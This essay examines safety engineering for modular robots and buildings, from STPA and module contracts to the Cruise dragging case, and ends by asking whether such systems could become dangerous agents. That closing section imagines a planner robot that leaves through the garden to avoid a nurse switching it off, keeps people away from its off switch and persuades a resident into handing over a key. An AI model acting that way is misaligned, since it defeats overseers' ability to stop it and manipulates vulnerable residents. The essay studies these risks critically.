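In the building, a fire rule unlocks the outer doors when a smoke detector goes off, and a security rule locks them at 10 p.m. The installer tested the fire rule one morning and the security rule one night, and both worked. If smoke appears at 9:58 p.m., the fire rule unlocks the doors, and two minutes later the security rule locks them again with people still inside.

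Ranking fire above security fixes that case, but it also lets smoke from burnt toast open the outer doors at midnight. Some residents have dementia and may wander into the road. The building would need another safeguard, such as an alarm that calls staff to every door the fire rule has opened.

Leveson's *STPA Handbook* introduces a method for finding these conflicts, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA. The analyst takes each command in turn and asks how it could cause harm if it is missing, if it comes in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. For the command that locks the outer doors, some of the answers might be:

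| Problem with the lock command | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Missing | The doors stay open after a false alarm, and a confused resident walks out |
| Wrong circumstances | The ten o'clock rule traps people in a fire |
| Too early | The doors lock while the last visitors are still inside |
| Lasts too long | An ambulance crew cannot get in |

The table can contain only what the analyst thinks of, but it covers the rules that join the modules, which are missed when each module is tested separately.

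### Contracts between modules

A more formal approach is to write an assume-guarantee contract for each part. The contract states what the part will deliver if its inputs and surroundings meet certain conditions. An engineer can then check that each part's guarantee satisfies the next part's assumptions.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Vision module | The lights are on and the lens is clean | Reports every person within 5 m, at most 0.2 s late and with a position error of at most 15 cm |
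| Manager program | Reports of that quality arrive | Orders a stop within 0.1 s of a report closer than 1 m |
| Walking module | The order arrives and the floor is dry | Brings the robot from 1.2 m/s to a standstill within 40 cm |

The robot covers 36 cm during the two delays and 40 cm while stopping. With 15 cm for the position error, it needs 91 cm, so it stops 9 cm short of a person who is standing still.

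If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, the two collide, even though every part has fulfilled its contract. The robot takes about 0.97 seconds to stop, counting the delays, and the person walks 97 cm in that time, so together they cover 1.88 m. Nobody had written down the assumption that people stand still. Stopping for anyone within 1.9 m would solve the problem, but the robot would hardly move in a busy corridor.

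Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. The vision module's positions may be accurate only if the head is steady, and a walking module that steps around obstacles may keep the head steady only if those positions are accurate. Assuming both guarantees doesn't prove either, because both could fail together. The usual remedy is to order the guarantees in time. If each module's output depends only on what the other did in earlier steps, and the robot starts steady with accurate positions, then both guarantees hold at the first step, then at the second, and so on. If a shove from a passer-by breaks an assumption at any step, the later guarantees no longer follow.

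The most important guarantee here, that the vision module reports every person, is also the hardest to write. Nobody can define a person's appearance in pixels, which is why engineers trained a network instead of writing a rule. Even in ordinary words, it is unclear whether "every person" includes someone under a blanket in a wheelchair, a hand reaching round a door, or a resident lying on the floor.

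Testing can only put an upper limit on how often the module misses someone. If it finds all 10,000 people in a test, a tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3 in 10,000. A robot that meets 200 people a day has 73,000 encounters a year, so even with a perfect test score it could still miss up to about 22 people a year. This also assumes that the corridor resembles the test pictures, and that resemblance is as hard to define in pixels as a person is.

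A builder can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a simpler guarantee. A laser scanner can detect anything solid within a metre at the height of its beam, without identifying it. The robot would then stop for trolleys and curtains as well as people, and it could still miss an arm above the beam.

### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture is meant for machines with a part that nobody can fully verify. Qin and colleagues summarise it as a high-performance controller and a controller that engineers can trust, with the machine switching between them depending on a monitored condition. In the care-home robot, the frozen walking network would be the high-performance controller, and the manager program could monitor the condition.

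The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller still has room to act. Suppose the robot is heading for a staircase at 1.2 m/s and the trusted controller can only stop it. With the same delays and stopping distance as before, the monitor has to switch at least 76 cm from the edge. If it were set to switch at 50 cm, the robot would go over the edge before it could stop.

The trusted controller is difficult to build for a legged robot because it has to cope with any posture the other controller might leave the robot in. A wheeled robot can brake, but a two-legged robot in mid-stride has to take another step, and a controller that can do that reliably is no longer simple. The monitor also needs a source of information that doesn't share the fault it is supposed to catch. If it gets the position of the stairs from the vision module, it won't help when that module is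 wrong.

Buildings are easier than robots because many of their processes are slow. In 2018 DeepMind described a system that controlled the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the best ones within safety limits. A local control system checked these settings again before applying them, and operators could return to ordinary automatic control at any time. In 2022 DeepMind reported that live trials of related methods, run with the equipment company Trane Technologies, saved about 9% and 13% of the energy at two commercial buildings. The networks in these systems predict and plan, so they are very different from the pure design, but the local check did much the same job as a manager program. It also had more time to act than it would in a robot, since a data hall takes minutes to overheat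 and a robot can fall in about a second.

### A safety layer that froze the arm

A check on commands can pass its tests and still make the machine useless. Qin and colleagues, whose timed modules kept losing the peg, also built a safety layer of hand-written rules between the modules and the motors of their simulated arms. The rules capped the hand's speed, blocked outward movement near the edge of the workspace, kept the hand out of a forbidden zone, and limited a quantity labelled "force" in the settings file. The team deliberately sent unsafe commands during 50 attempts at each of six tasks, with and without the layer.

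| Task | Violations removed | Commands cancelled by the forbidden-zone rule | Successes in 50 attempts, without and with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 100% | 100% | 0 and 0 |
| Place an object | 99.2% | 97.9% | 0 and 0 |
| Stack blocks | 100% | 99.8% | 0 and 0 |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 98.2% | 98.0% | 0 and 0 |
| Put several objects in bins | 100% | 100% | 0 and 0 |
| Peg in hole, two arms | 34.9% | 75.1% | 1 and 0 |

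The layer allowed almost no violations on the first five tasks and added less than 0.03 milliseconds to each command, but it prevented violations by keeping the arms almost still. The success counts are weak evidence that the layer harmed performance, because four of the tasks ran untrained modules with random weights, and the trained stacking modules never succeeded even without the layer. Only the two-arm task succeeded without the layer, and only once. The share of cancelled commands is much stronger evidence, because no module could do its job with three quarters or more of its commands replaced by zeros.

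The main cause was that the settings put the forbidden zone, a 10 cm square, in the middle of the workspace instead of at its edge. The layer added an 8 cm margin on every side, which made the zone 26 cm across. The hand had to cross this zone to do its work, and once it was inside, the layer cancelled every command, including commands to move back out.

The released code had another mistake. The layer looked up the hand's position under a name that no other part of the program supplied, so it found nothing and used zero for all three coordinates. That point lay inside the forbidden zone, so the layer would cancel every movement wherever the hand was. If the zone had been in the right place, this mistake could have been more dangerous, because the layer would have kept checking a harmless point no matter where the hand moved. The team supplied the real positions for the runs in the table,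 and the arms still froze, so the misplaced zone was enough to freeze them.

On the two-arm task, the layer checked only the first arm's position, so unsafe commands to the second arm went through, and 3,973 of the 6,099 violations remained. The layer also did not measure contact force. Its force rule checked only the size of the movement command.

The team's original test recorded violations, blocked commands and computing time, but not whether the arm finished its task, so a layer that stopped the robot got an excellent score. Qin and colleagues conclude that two simple checks would have caught the mistakes. One confirms that the layer allows a known good movement, and the other that the position it uses matches the simulator's. The layer was inactive in their release and timer experiments, so those results stand. They examined only their own system, so they cannot say how common such mistakes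 are. But the layer was as simple as the manager program in the pure design, and an engineer could have read every rule in it without noticing that the zone was in the wrong place.

### When stopping causes the harm

A robot arm on a table does little damage when it stops moving, but a walking robot falls if its power is cut, because its motors must constantly correct its balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by an executive at a company that sells robot safety systems, warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

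The care-home robot's rule to stop for anyone within a metre could cause this injury. If stopping cuts the power, a 1.3 m tall robot can topple onto the person who triggered the rule. A 38 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 60 cm releases as much energy as a 38 kg sack falling the same distance.

Engineers therefore distinguish a category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, from a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling over, as heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes why the company needed a category 1 stop for Digit, its humanoid warehouse robot. One version of Digit had a safety controller outside the robot, and it fell if communication failed. Agility then added a safety computer inside the robot and a category 1 stop, but still kept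 the Digits it had deployed behind barriers.

Agility designed Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026, to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses new sensors and AI to detect people, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come*, describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A low posture leaves the robot less far to fall, but a kneeling robot could land on a resident who has collapsed at its feet, or block the doorway of room 4 more completely than a standing one. The robot also needs working balance control to kneel or stop gently, so neither response is dependable if the fault is in the walking module.

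Even after a safe stop, a machine's next movement can do harm. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car then classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 m) and severely injuring her. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it gets the car out of traffic.

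General Motors commissioned an analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found three errors behind the car's decision to move again. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own location. Unlike the reactor accident, this one involved parts that made mistakes. But as at the chemical plant, a fixed response that was usually sensible made the situation worse. Cruise's car had already stopped, unlike Uber's car in Tempe, which braked too late, and it would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed where it was.

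Leveson treats the company and its regulators as part of the system that has to prevent accidents, and Cruise and its regulators also failed to exchange information. According to a law firm's review, whose findings Cruise published, staff played, or tried to play, a video for regulators that included the dragging, but did not point it out. The review did not establish that staff had meant to mislead regulators.

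A care home could require a robot that hits someone to stay still until a member of staff releases it. That rule would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but it could leave a robot blocking an exit during a fire. Staff therefore need to be able to release the robot quickly, and it needs to be light enough for one nurse to push aside.

### Standards for robots that have to balance

Most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, according to IEEE (2025), an engineering society. ISO, the international standards organisation, is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that can become unstable without power. A committee was reviewing a draft in June 2026. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which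 would mean publication around mid-2028.

The new standard will not cover the care-home robot, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For other settings, ISO refers readers to separate standards, such as ISO 13482. Another ISO draft sets out safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, but in January 2026 it was still at an early stage. Before Digit 5 appeared, Agility's Peggy Johnson told ITPro (*Can robots work safely alongside humans?*) that no humanoid was certified to work outside a protected area. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

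China is further along. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to an interview with one of the lead drafters in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They cover perception, planning, movement and handling objects separately, and are meant to make interfaces uniform so that suppliers can make parts for many robots. A robot must update its joint and posture data at least 200 times a second, and grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time. A robot could meet these requirements and still get stuck in the doorway of room 4.

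One figure, the suggested top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, does apply to the whole robot. With the delays, position error and braking strength from the contract example, a robot moving at that speed would stop about 5 cm short of someone walking towards it, so the one-metre rule would be just enough.

These six standards mostly concern technical performance. China's industry ministry announced on 2 December 2026 that it would consult on plans for nine mandatory humanoid standards, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The ethics standard would require a single control that turns off a robot's emotional mode, and would forbid designs that encourage emotional dependence. A manufacturer could easily meet the first requirement if emotion is a separate module and the manager program still works when the module's numbers stop arriving.

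### One fault that disables several modules

Builders often add a second detector in case the first one fails, but a shared cause can make both fail, as fog did in the self-driving example. Engineers call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor. If each detector misses one person in 1,000 and the beta factor is 5%, both miss the same person about once in 20,000 encounters, instead of the once in a million expected if their failures were independent. Reducing the beta factor usually helps more than slightly improving either detector.

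On the care-home robot, a shared camera is an obvious common cause of failure. One greasy thumbprint on the lens can affect the vision module, the emotion module and any backup detector that uses the same pictures. The shared battery is another common cause. When the legs work hard to recover from a stumble, they draw a large current, and a weak battery's voltage may drop far enough to restart the computer. The robot then loses vision, balance control and the manager program before it has regained its balance. A small separate battery for the computer would prevent that.

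A stopped clock is harder to notice because it disables the checks that should reveal it. The manager program uses time stamps to reject old pictures and time limits to detect a module that has stopped responding. If the clock stops, every picture can seem new and no time limit expires. A separate hardware timer can catch this by raising an alarm unless the manager program signals it at regular intervals. On a wheeled robot the timer could cut the power, but on a legged one it has to trigger a controlled stop.

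In a building, a power cut can stop the cameras, the lifts and the door controller together. Some electric locks open when they lose power and others stay shut, so whether people can leave depends on which kind is installed. Modules that share a computer can also interfere with each other. For example, the vision module can use so much processing time that the manager program runs late. Aircraft designers limit this by partitioning their computers, which gives each program its own memory and a reserved share of processing time.

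The manager program is a single point of failure because all the modules depend on it. If it crashes just after requesting 1.2 m/s, a walking module that keeps following the last request will walk until it hits something. The walking module should therefore come to a controlled stop if no new request arrives within a few tenths of a second. Brooks's layers put a similar time limit on their takeovers.

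Adding a second manager program for protection would require another program to choose between the two. Leveson cites an experimental NASA aircraft that had two versions of its control system. All the software problems that appeared in its flight tests came from the program that managed this duplication, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. Hardware added for safety can also cause accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

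The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from such cases that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts depend closely on each other and interact in complex ways. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because the only remedy Perrow considered was adding backups. They prefer removing hazards or making the parts less dependent on each other. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. A building could have a separate manager program on each floor and run its cleaning machines only in empty corridors.

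The simplest way to remove a hazard from the care-home robot may be to replace its legs with wheels. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. In a home with lifts and level floors, a robot with a wide, heavy wheeled base could do the same errands and stay upright with its power off, so its emergency stop could simply cut the motors and apply a brake.

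## Whether a system with no intelligent manager can still become a dangerous agent

Wheels and a good brake would keep the care-home robot from falling on anyone. They would not help against a machine that harmed people in pursuit of a goal, which is what many AI safety researchers fear most from very capable AI. Such a machine would be an agent in a strong sense. It would choose actions for their expected results, over long periods and in many kinds of situation, and it would look for another way when someone blocked the first. Supporters of the modular design hope that it can never become one, for these reasons:

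1. No module has goals beyond its own small job.
2. The manager program has no goals of its own.
3. A harmful long-range plan has to come from a part with broad goals.

If all of these are true, the machine cannot form such a plan. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, made a similar case for systems of narrow AI services that stay fixed after release. Lee argued that these services would not plan long-term because each does a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Lee compared the part that coordinates the services to a search engine, but it would also have to notice when a service was missing and request a new one, which makes it much cleverer than a manager program.

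### A module that contains more than its job

In *Intelligence modules*, Armstrong (2015) examined Eric Drexler's idea of splitting an AI into labelled parts, such as modules for motivation, modelling the world and understanding language. Armstrong's main worry was that a module might contain more than its label suggests. For example, a language module could be a general intelligence motivated to understand language, and it would presumably do very well on any test of that ability.

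The care-home robot has no language module, because a touchscreen and a lookup table handle its requests. If the home wants a robot that residents can talk to, the installer will probably add a large language model, and Armstrong's worry will become practical.

Armstrong listed about a dozen possible safeguards, partly for a future AI that designs its own successor as a set of modules. Some of these safeguards can be turned into tests for a current language module.

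| Armstrong's requirement | What a tester could do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The module is as short as possible for its purpose | Look for a smaller network that does the job equally well | Nobody can show that a large network is the smallest possible |
| It works with unfamiliar partner modules | Connect it to another maker's modules | A general intelligence might pass more easily than a narrow module |
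| It copes with the same information in a new form, but gets worse if the world is very different | Rephrase the requests, then describe an imaginary home with strange rules | A large language model may cope with both, and so fail the test |
| A small change cannot give it other abilities | Retrain it briefly for another job | The result covers only the jobs that the tester tries |

The test with unfamiliar partners is still worth running because it detects modules that work only with each other, but it doesn't test whether a module is narrow.

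Drexler's original suggestion, requiring the shortest possible code, has a similar weakness. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed that a capable AI write the most compact system that could still learn almost anything. Compression would remove knowledge such as vocabulary, which takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, but keep the ability to learn, just as an infant can learn any language without knowing a word of one. A very short program can therefore be very general. Drexler relied on further steps to make it narrow: teaching each copy a single subject, compressing it again so that it could no longer learn, and restarting it from the same state for every task. Freezing a language module and clearing its memory between conversations would roughly match the last two steps.

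Cutting a large network down to one job is also difficult. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) removed neurons from a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to specialise it in Python code, then retrained what was left. With moderate retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed to matter least for Python. The model apparently had no separate Python section to keep. They did not check which of the model's other skills survived.

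They did check this in a much smaller network that had learned to solve two sets of puzzles about strings of ones and zeros. They removed as many neurons as they could while keeping the network's skill at one set, but a little retraining often brought back part of its skill at the other. When they trained the network with a penalty that concentrated its weights in fewer neurons before removing any, the unwanted skill did not come back. This is close to Armstrong's test of whether a small change can give a module other abilities, and it shows that a network can pass that test, at least on a toy problem.

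Some narrow skills may also need broad training. In one experiment, networks had to tell whether 16 particular digits contained an odd number of ones. None of 40 networks learned to do this from examples of that task alone, even with two billion examples. When the training also included four easier tasks, each using four of the 16 digits, 27 of 40 networks learned it. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. A walking module probably doesn't either, but a language module needs to know a good deal about people to understand "the lady with the blue frame wants her usual".

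### Broad knowledge with a small goal

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a system can have broad knowledge without broad goals. In Drexler's view, AI could become superhuman as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, and nobody would need to build a single all-purpose agent. His main example is a translation system, which might benefit from knowing psychology, history and chemistry, but whose task ends with the translated text.

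The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many different goals would lead an intelligent system to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost anything else. Drexler replied that this applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. Even a goal with a narrow subject can be unsafe. He recalled a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess might have reason to turn all available resources into chess-playing machinery. A machine that must choose its next move within one second, on the computer it already has, gains nothing from doing this.

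Drexler also expected developers to remove unneeded abilities because they cost money to run. This prediction has held up less well. Michaud and colleagues observe that the best system in a given field is now usually a general one, and that developers typically make specialised models by adapting general ones. A care home that buys a language module today will therefore get many abilities it does not need.

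The interface still limits what those abilities can do. Even if the walking module were highly intelligent, it would receive only speeds and readings from the joints and tilt sensor, and could send only motor commands. It would have little chance of finding out that the care home existed. A language module that talks to residents all day has far more information and influence, so the premise that modules have only small goals is harder to check for that module and more important.

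### Goal-like behaviour without a goal

An inspector can confirm that a manager program of a few dozen lines contains no broad goal, but the robot may still behave as if it had one. For example, it goes to the charger when its battery falls below 20%, which keeps it running even though no part of it represents staying in operation as a goal. Drexler calls such tendencies tropisms, after the word for a plant's growth towards light. He argues that attributing a will to a system because of its tropisms is like attributing a will to an economy.

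Tropisms can become harmful if someone selects for them, even unintentionally. Suppose the manufacturer tries several voices for the robot and keeps whichever one leads to the most use. If residents hesitate to switch off a robot that sounds hurt, the manufacturer will keep that voice, and may choose one that sounds even more hurt in the next round of trials. Neither the modules nor the manager program would have planned this, and perhaps nobody at the company would have either. Drexler accepts that evolution produced powerful agents from simpler creatures, and calls the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour "a real concern". In the care home the process would at least be slow, because it could advance only when the manufacturer released a new version.

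### Many limited agents working together

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of many limited agents rather than as one broadly capable agent. In its example, one agent receives a request for a financial report, asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. The paper adds that a group of agents, like a company, may have motivations that differ from those of its members. This is a hypothesis about future networks of agents, and the paper presents no experiment that tests it.

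Little of this applies to the pure design. Tomašev and colleagues treat communication and coordination as a prerequisite, without which even skilled agents would remain isolated. Their agents can find each other, pass on tasks and perhaps buy each other's services. In the pure design, the vision module cannot send the walking module a request, because its messages have no field for one and the walking module could not interpret it. Tomašev and colleagues are also less concerned about systems that developers deliberately build from modules, since the developers can include safeguards.

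Drexler had earlier argued that even highly intelligent systems would find it hard to conspire if they were numerous, differed in knowledge and role, and each made single decisions with no memory of earlier ones. He pointed out that a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another system's purpose. Most frozen modules fit this description well. A module with a long-lasting running state fits it less well, although a state consisting of one number, such as a mood level, could hardly hold enough information for a conspiracy.

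The patchwork hypothesis becomes more relevant if several parts of a building can exchange messages in ordinary language. The lift company, the cleaning company and the security company might each supply an agent that accepts written requests from the others. Two robots with language modules could also hear each other's loudspeakers in the corridor, a connection that no interface document would list. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a network's abilities could jump suddenly if someone introduced a smarter program for distributing tasks. In the modular robot, that would mean replacing the manager program.

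### The pressure to make the manager smarter

The best-known criticisms of Drexler's proposal mostly concern whether people would stick to it. *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019) describes a dilemma for these "comprehensive AI services". Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo doubted that complex work can be divided neatly among separate services. Writing the critique, for example, required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly updating it, and Ngo could not see how separate services would share that job. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so merging services that need similar faculties would probably be more efficient. Even if the services remained separate, combining them for new tasks would require an overseer with a broad understanding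 of the world. The overseer would probably also have to carry out and monitor long-term plans. If it had goals, it could use all the services to achieve them.

The manager program is an overseer without any of those abilities, so this danger does not apply to it. That lack of ability also makes it hard to sell. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer could consist of bounded services, and thought their real disagreement was about how competitive that arrangement would be. Ngo also accepted that a superintelligent system of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent with unlimited goals.

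Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect tool AIs to lose out to agent AIs. Gwern uses "tools" to mean AIs that only supply information for people to act on. The care-home robot acts by itself, but it resembles a tool because it leaves the choice of errands, and any unusual decision, to the staff.

Owners have an economic reason to remove people from a process. If people account for a share h of the time it takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose an errand takes ten minutes, four of which the robot spends waiting for a nurse's approval. Even a robot that moved instantly would finish only 2.5 times as fast, so at some point the home gains more by dropping the approval than by buying a better robot. People can also become less reliable than the machines. Gwern describes chess contests in which humans worked with computers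 and at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

The other reason is that being able to act helps a system learn and reason, because it can choose what to examine and which data to collect. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only give advice, so it can match the tool whenever acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. That is a large assumption in a care home, where one bad experiment can injure someone.

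Companies do face commercial pressure to build agents, and language models already control some robots. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* likewise argues that AI companies are building agents because their customers want them. But the pressure varies by product. Spreadsheets still do nothing until somebody types in them, and few people want a lift that acts without instructions. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents or stop it in places. A care home has reason to fear rare disasters, so a simple manager could stay in use there for longer than in a warehouse.

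### The same modules under different managers

Suppose the care-home robot keeps its vision, walking and emotion modules, and gains a speech converter that turns spoken words into text and text into a voice. Only the manager changes, while the weights of all four modules stay fixed.

If people write every row of a lookup table, the robot that follows it can do nothing that the original program could not have done. But if the rows are a planning program's recorded answers, the robot can carry out a long and clever plan even though nothing inside it plans. For example, the robot's off switch might be on its back, and a row might read "person directly behind, within 1 m: walk forward". An inspector could take this for politeness, when the planning program chose it because robots that stay switched on deliver more water.

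Such a table is a counterexample to the premise that a harmful plan needs a part with broad goals, unless the computer that the manufacturer used last year counts as a part. The table may also be too big to inspect. With twenty readings that can each take four values, it has 4²⁰ rows, or about 1.1 trillion, and reading one row per second would take about 35,000 years. But it cannot respond to anything its columns leave out, such as staff starting to use a remote control to switch the robot off.

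If the manager is a planner, it predicts the results of different actions and picks the sequence with the best score. The robot can then do things that nobody wrote down, such as going through the garden when a trolley blocks the corridor. Whether it also does something worrying depends on how far ahead the planner scores results and what its model includes.

Suppose an errand takes eight minutes, and a nurse plans to switch the robot off for an hour after it delivers a cup to room 4. The robot could avoid this by leaving through the garden. That would take four more minutes, after which the nurse would give up.

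| What the planner counts | Let the nurse switch it off | Leave through the garden |
|---|---|---|
| This cup only | 1 cup | 1 cup |
| Further cups in the next four hours | 22 cups | 29 cups |

A planner that counts only the current cup of water has no reason to avoid a nurse who intends to switch the robot off. If it counts four hours of deliveries, it sends the robot out through the garden to avoid the nurse, even though the modules are the same and the goal of bringing people water sounds harmless. It can find this plan only if its model includes the nurse's intention and the effect of the switch.

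*Tools want to become agents* describes a related problem with planners that only give advice. If someone asks such a planner for the best way to achieve a goal with the available resources, the planner is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. This problem arises only if the planner can represent its own abilities, which a route finder does not do.

A language model learns about off switches from its training text, whereas the designer of a planner can leave them out of the planner's model. The language model also learns what nurses do, what visitors tend to believe and how people persuade each other. Anyone within range of the microphone can ask it to do something harmful. If a lift or another robot accepts messages in words, the language model can send it requests for help, and the patchwork hypothesis begins to apply.

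Existing modules can also be used for new purposes. The emotion module's distress number was meant for deciding when to call a nurse. A language model trying to get a resident to hand over a key could say a sentence, check whether the number fell, and choose the next sentence accordingly. The frozen module would then be measuring how well the persuasion was working, which nobody had tested it to do.

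A language model used as the manager need not have any long-range goal, and clearing its memory after each errand would make such a goal harder to pursue. But the builder could no longer rule out such goals by reading the manager's code. Checking the modules would not help either, because their weights are the same whichever manager is used.

The same clear interfaces that let a care home install a better vision module also let it install a far more capable manager in an afternoon. A builder who wants to argue that the system is safe because it lacks goals should therefore freeze the manager program too, give it a version number, and repeat the safety assessment whenever it is replaced, as if the machine were new.

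### Harm in pursuit of a goal and harm by malfunction

*AGI isn't just a technology* distinguishes a machine that decides to kill someone and plans how to do it from one that kills by accident or through misuse. The difference matters most when somebody tries to intervene. Suppose a robot is bringing the wrong pills to room 4 and a nurse shuts the door. The robot stops outside if the simple manager program is running it, but a planner that gives points for delivered pills may have it try to get in through the garden door.

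The modular design can reduce the danger of a machine that works around people's attempts to stop it. It does nothing to prevent simple malfunctions, which can become more serious as the modules improve. For example, a medicine module might be extremely good at persuading reluctant residents to take their pills. If someone accidentally swaps rooms 4 and 14 in the table, this module would get both residents to take the wrong pills, whereas a less persuasive one might fail with both and do no harm. If the manufacturer had sent the same faulty table to 10,000 robots, they could all make the mistake the same morning.

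A simple manager with very effective modules could therefore do a great deal of damage without wanting anything. Its main limitation is that it cannot adapt to countermeasures, so no part of the robot will have prepared for the staff to notice the problem and unplug it. This makes it safer than a capable agent in this respect, but does not protect anyone who takes the wrong pills before the staff notice.

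Misuse is different because a person supplies the goal. Drexler warns that AI services could empower people who intend harm, and a machine with no goals of its own has no basis for refusing them. Someone with access to the building's manager program could lock every outer door by changing one line, and inspecting the modules would not reveal the change.
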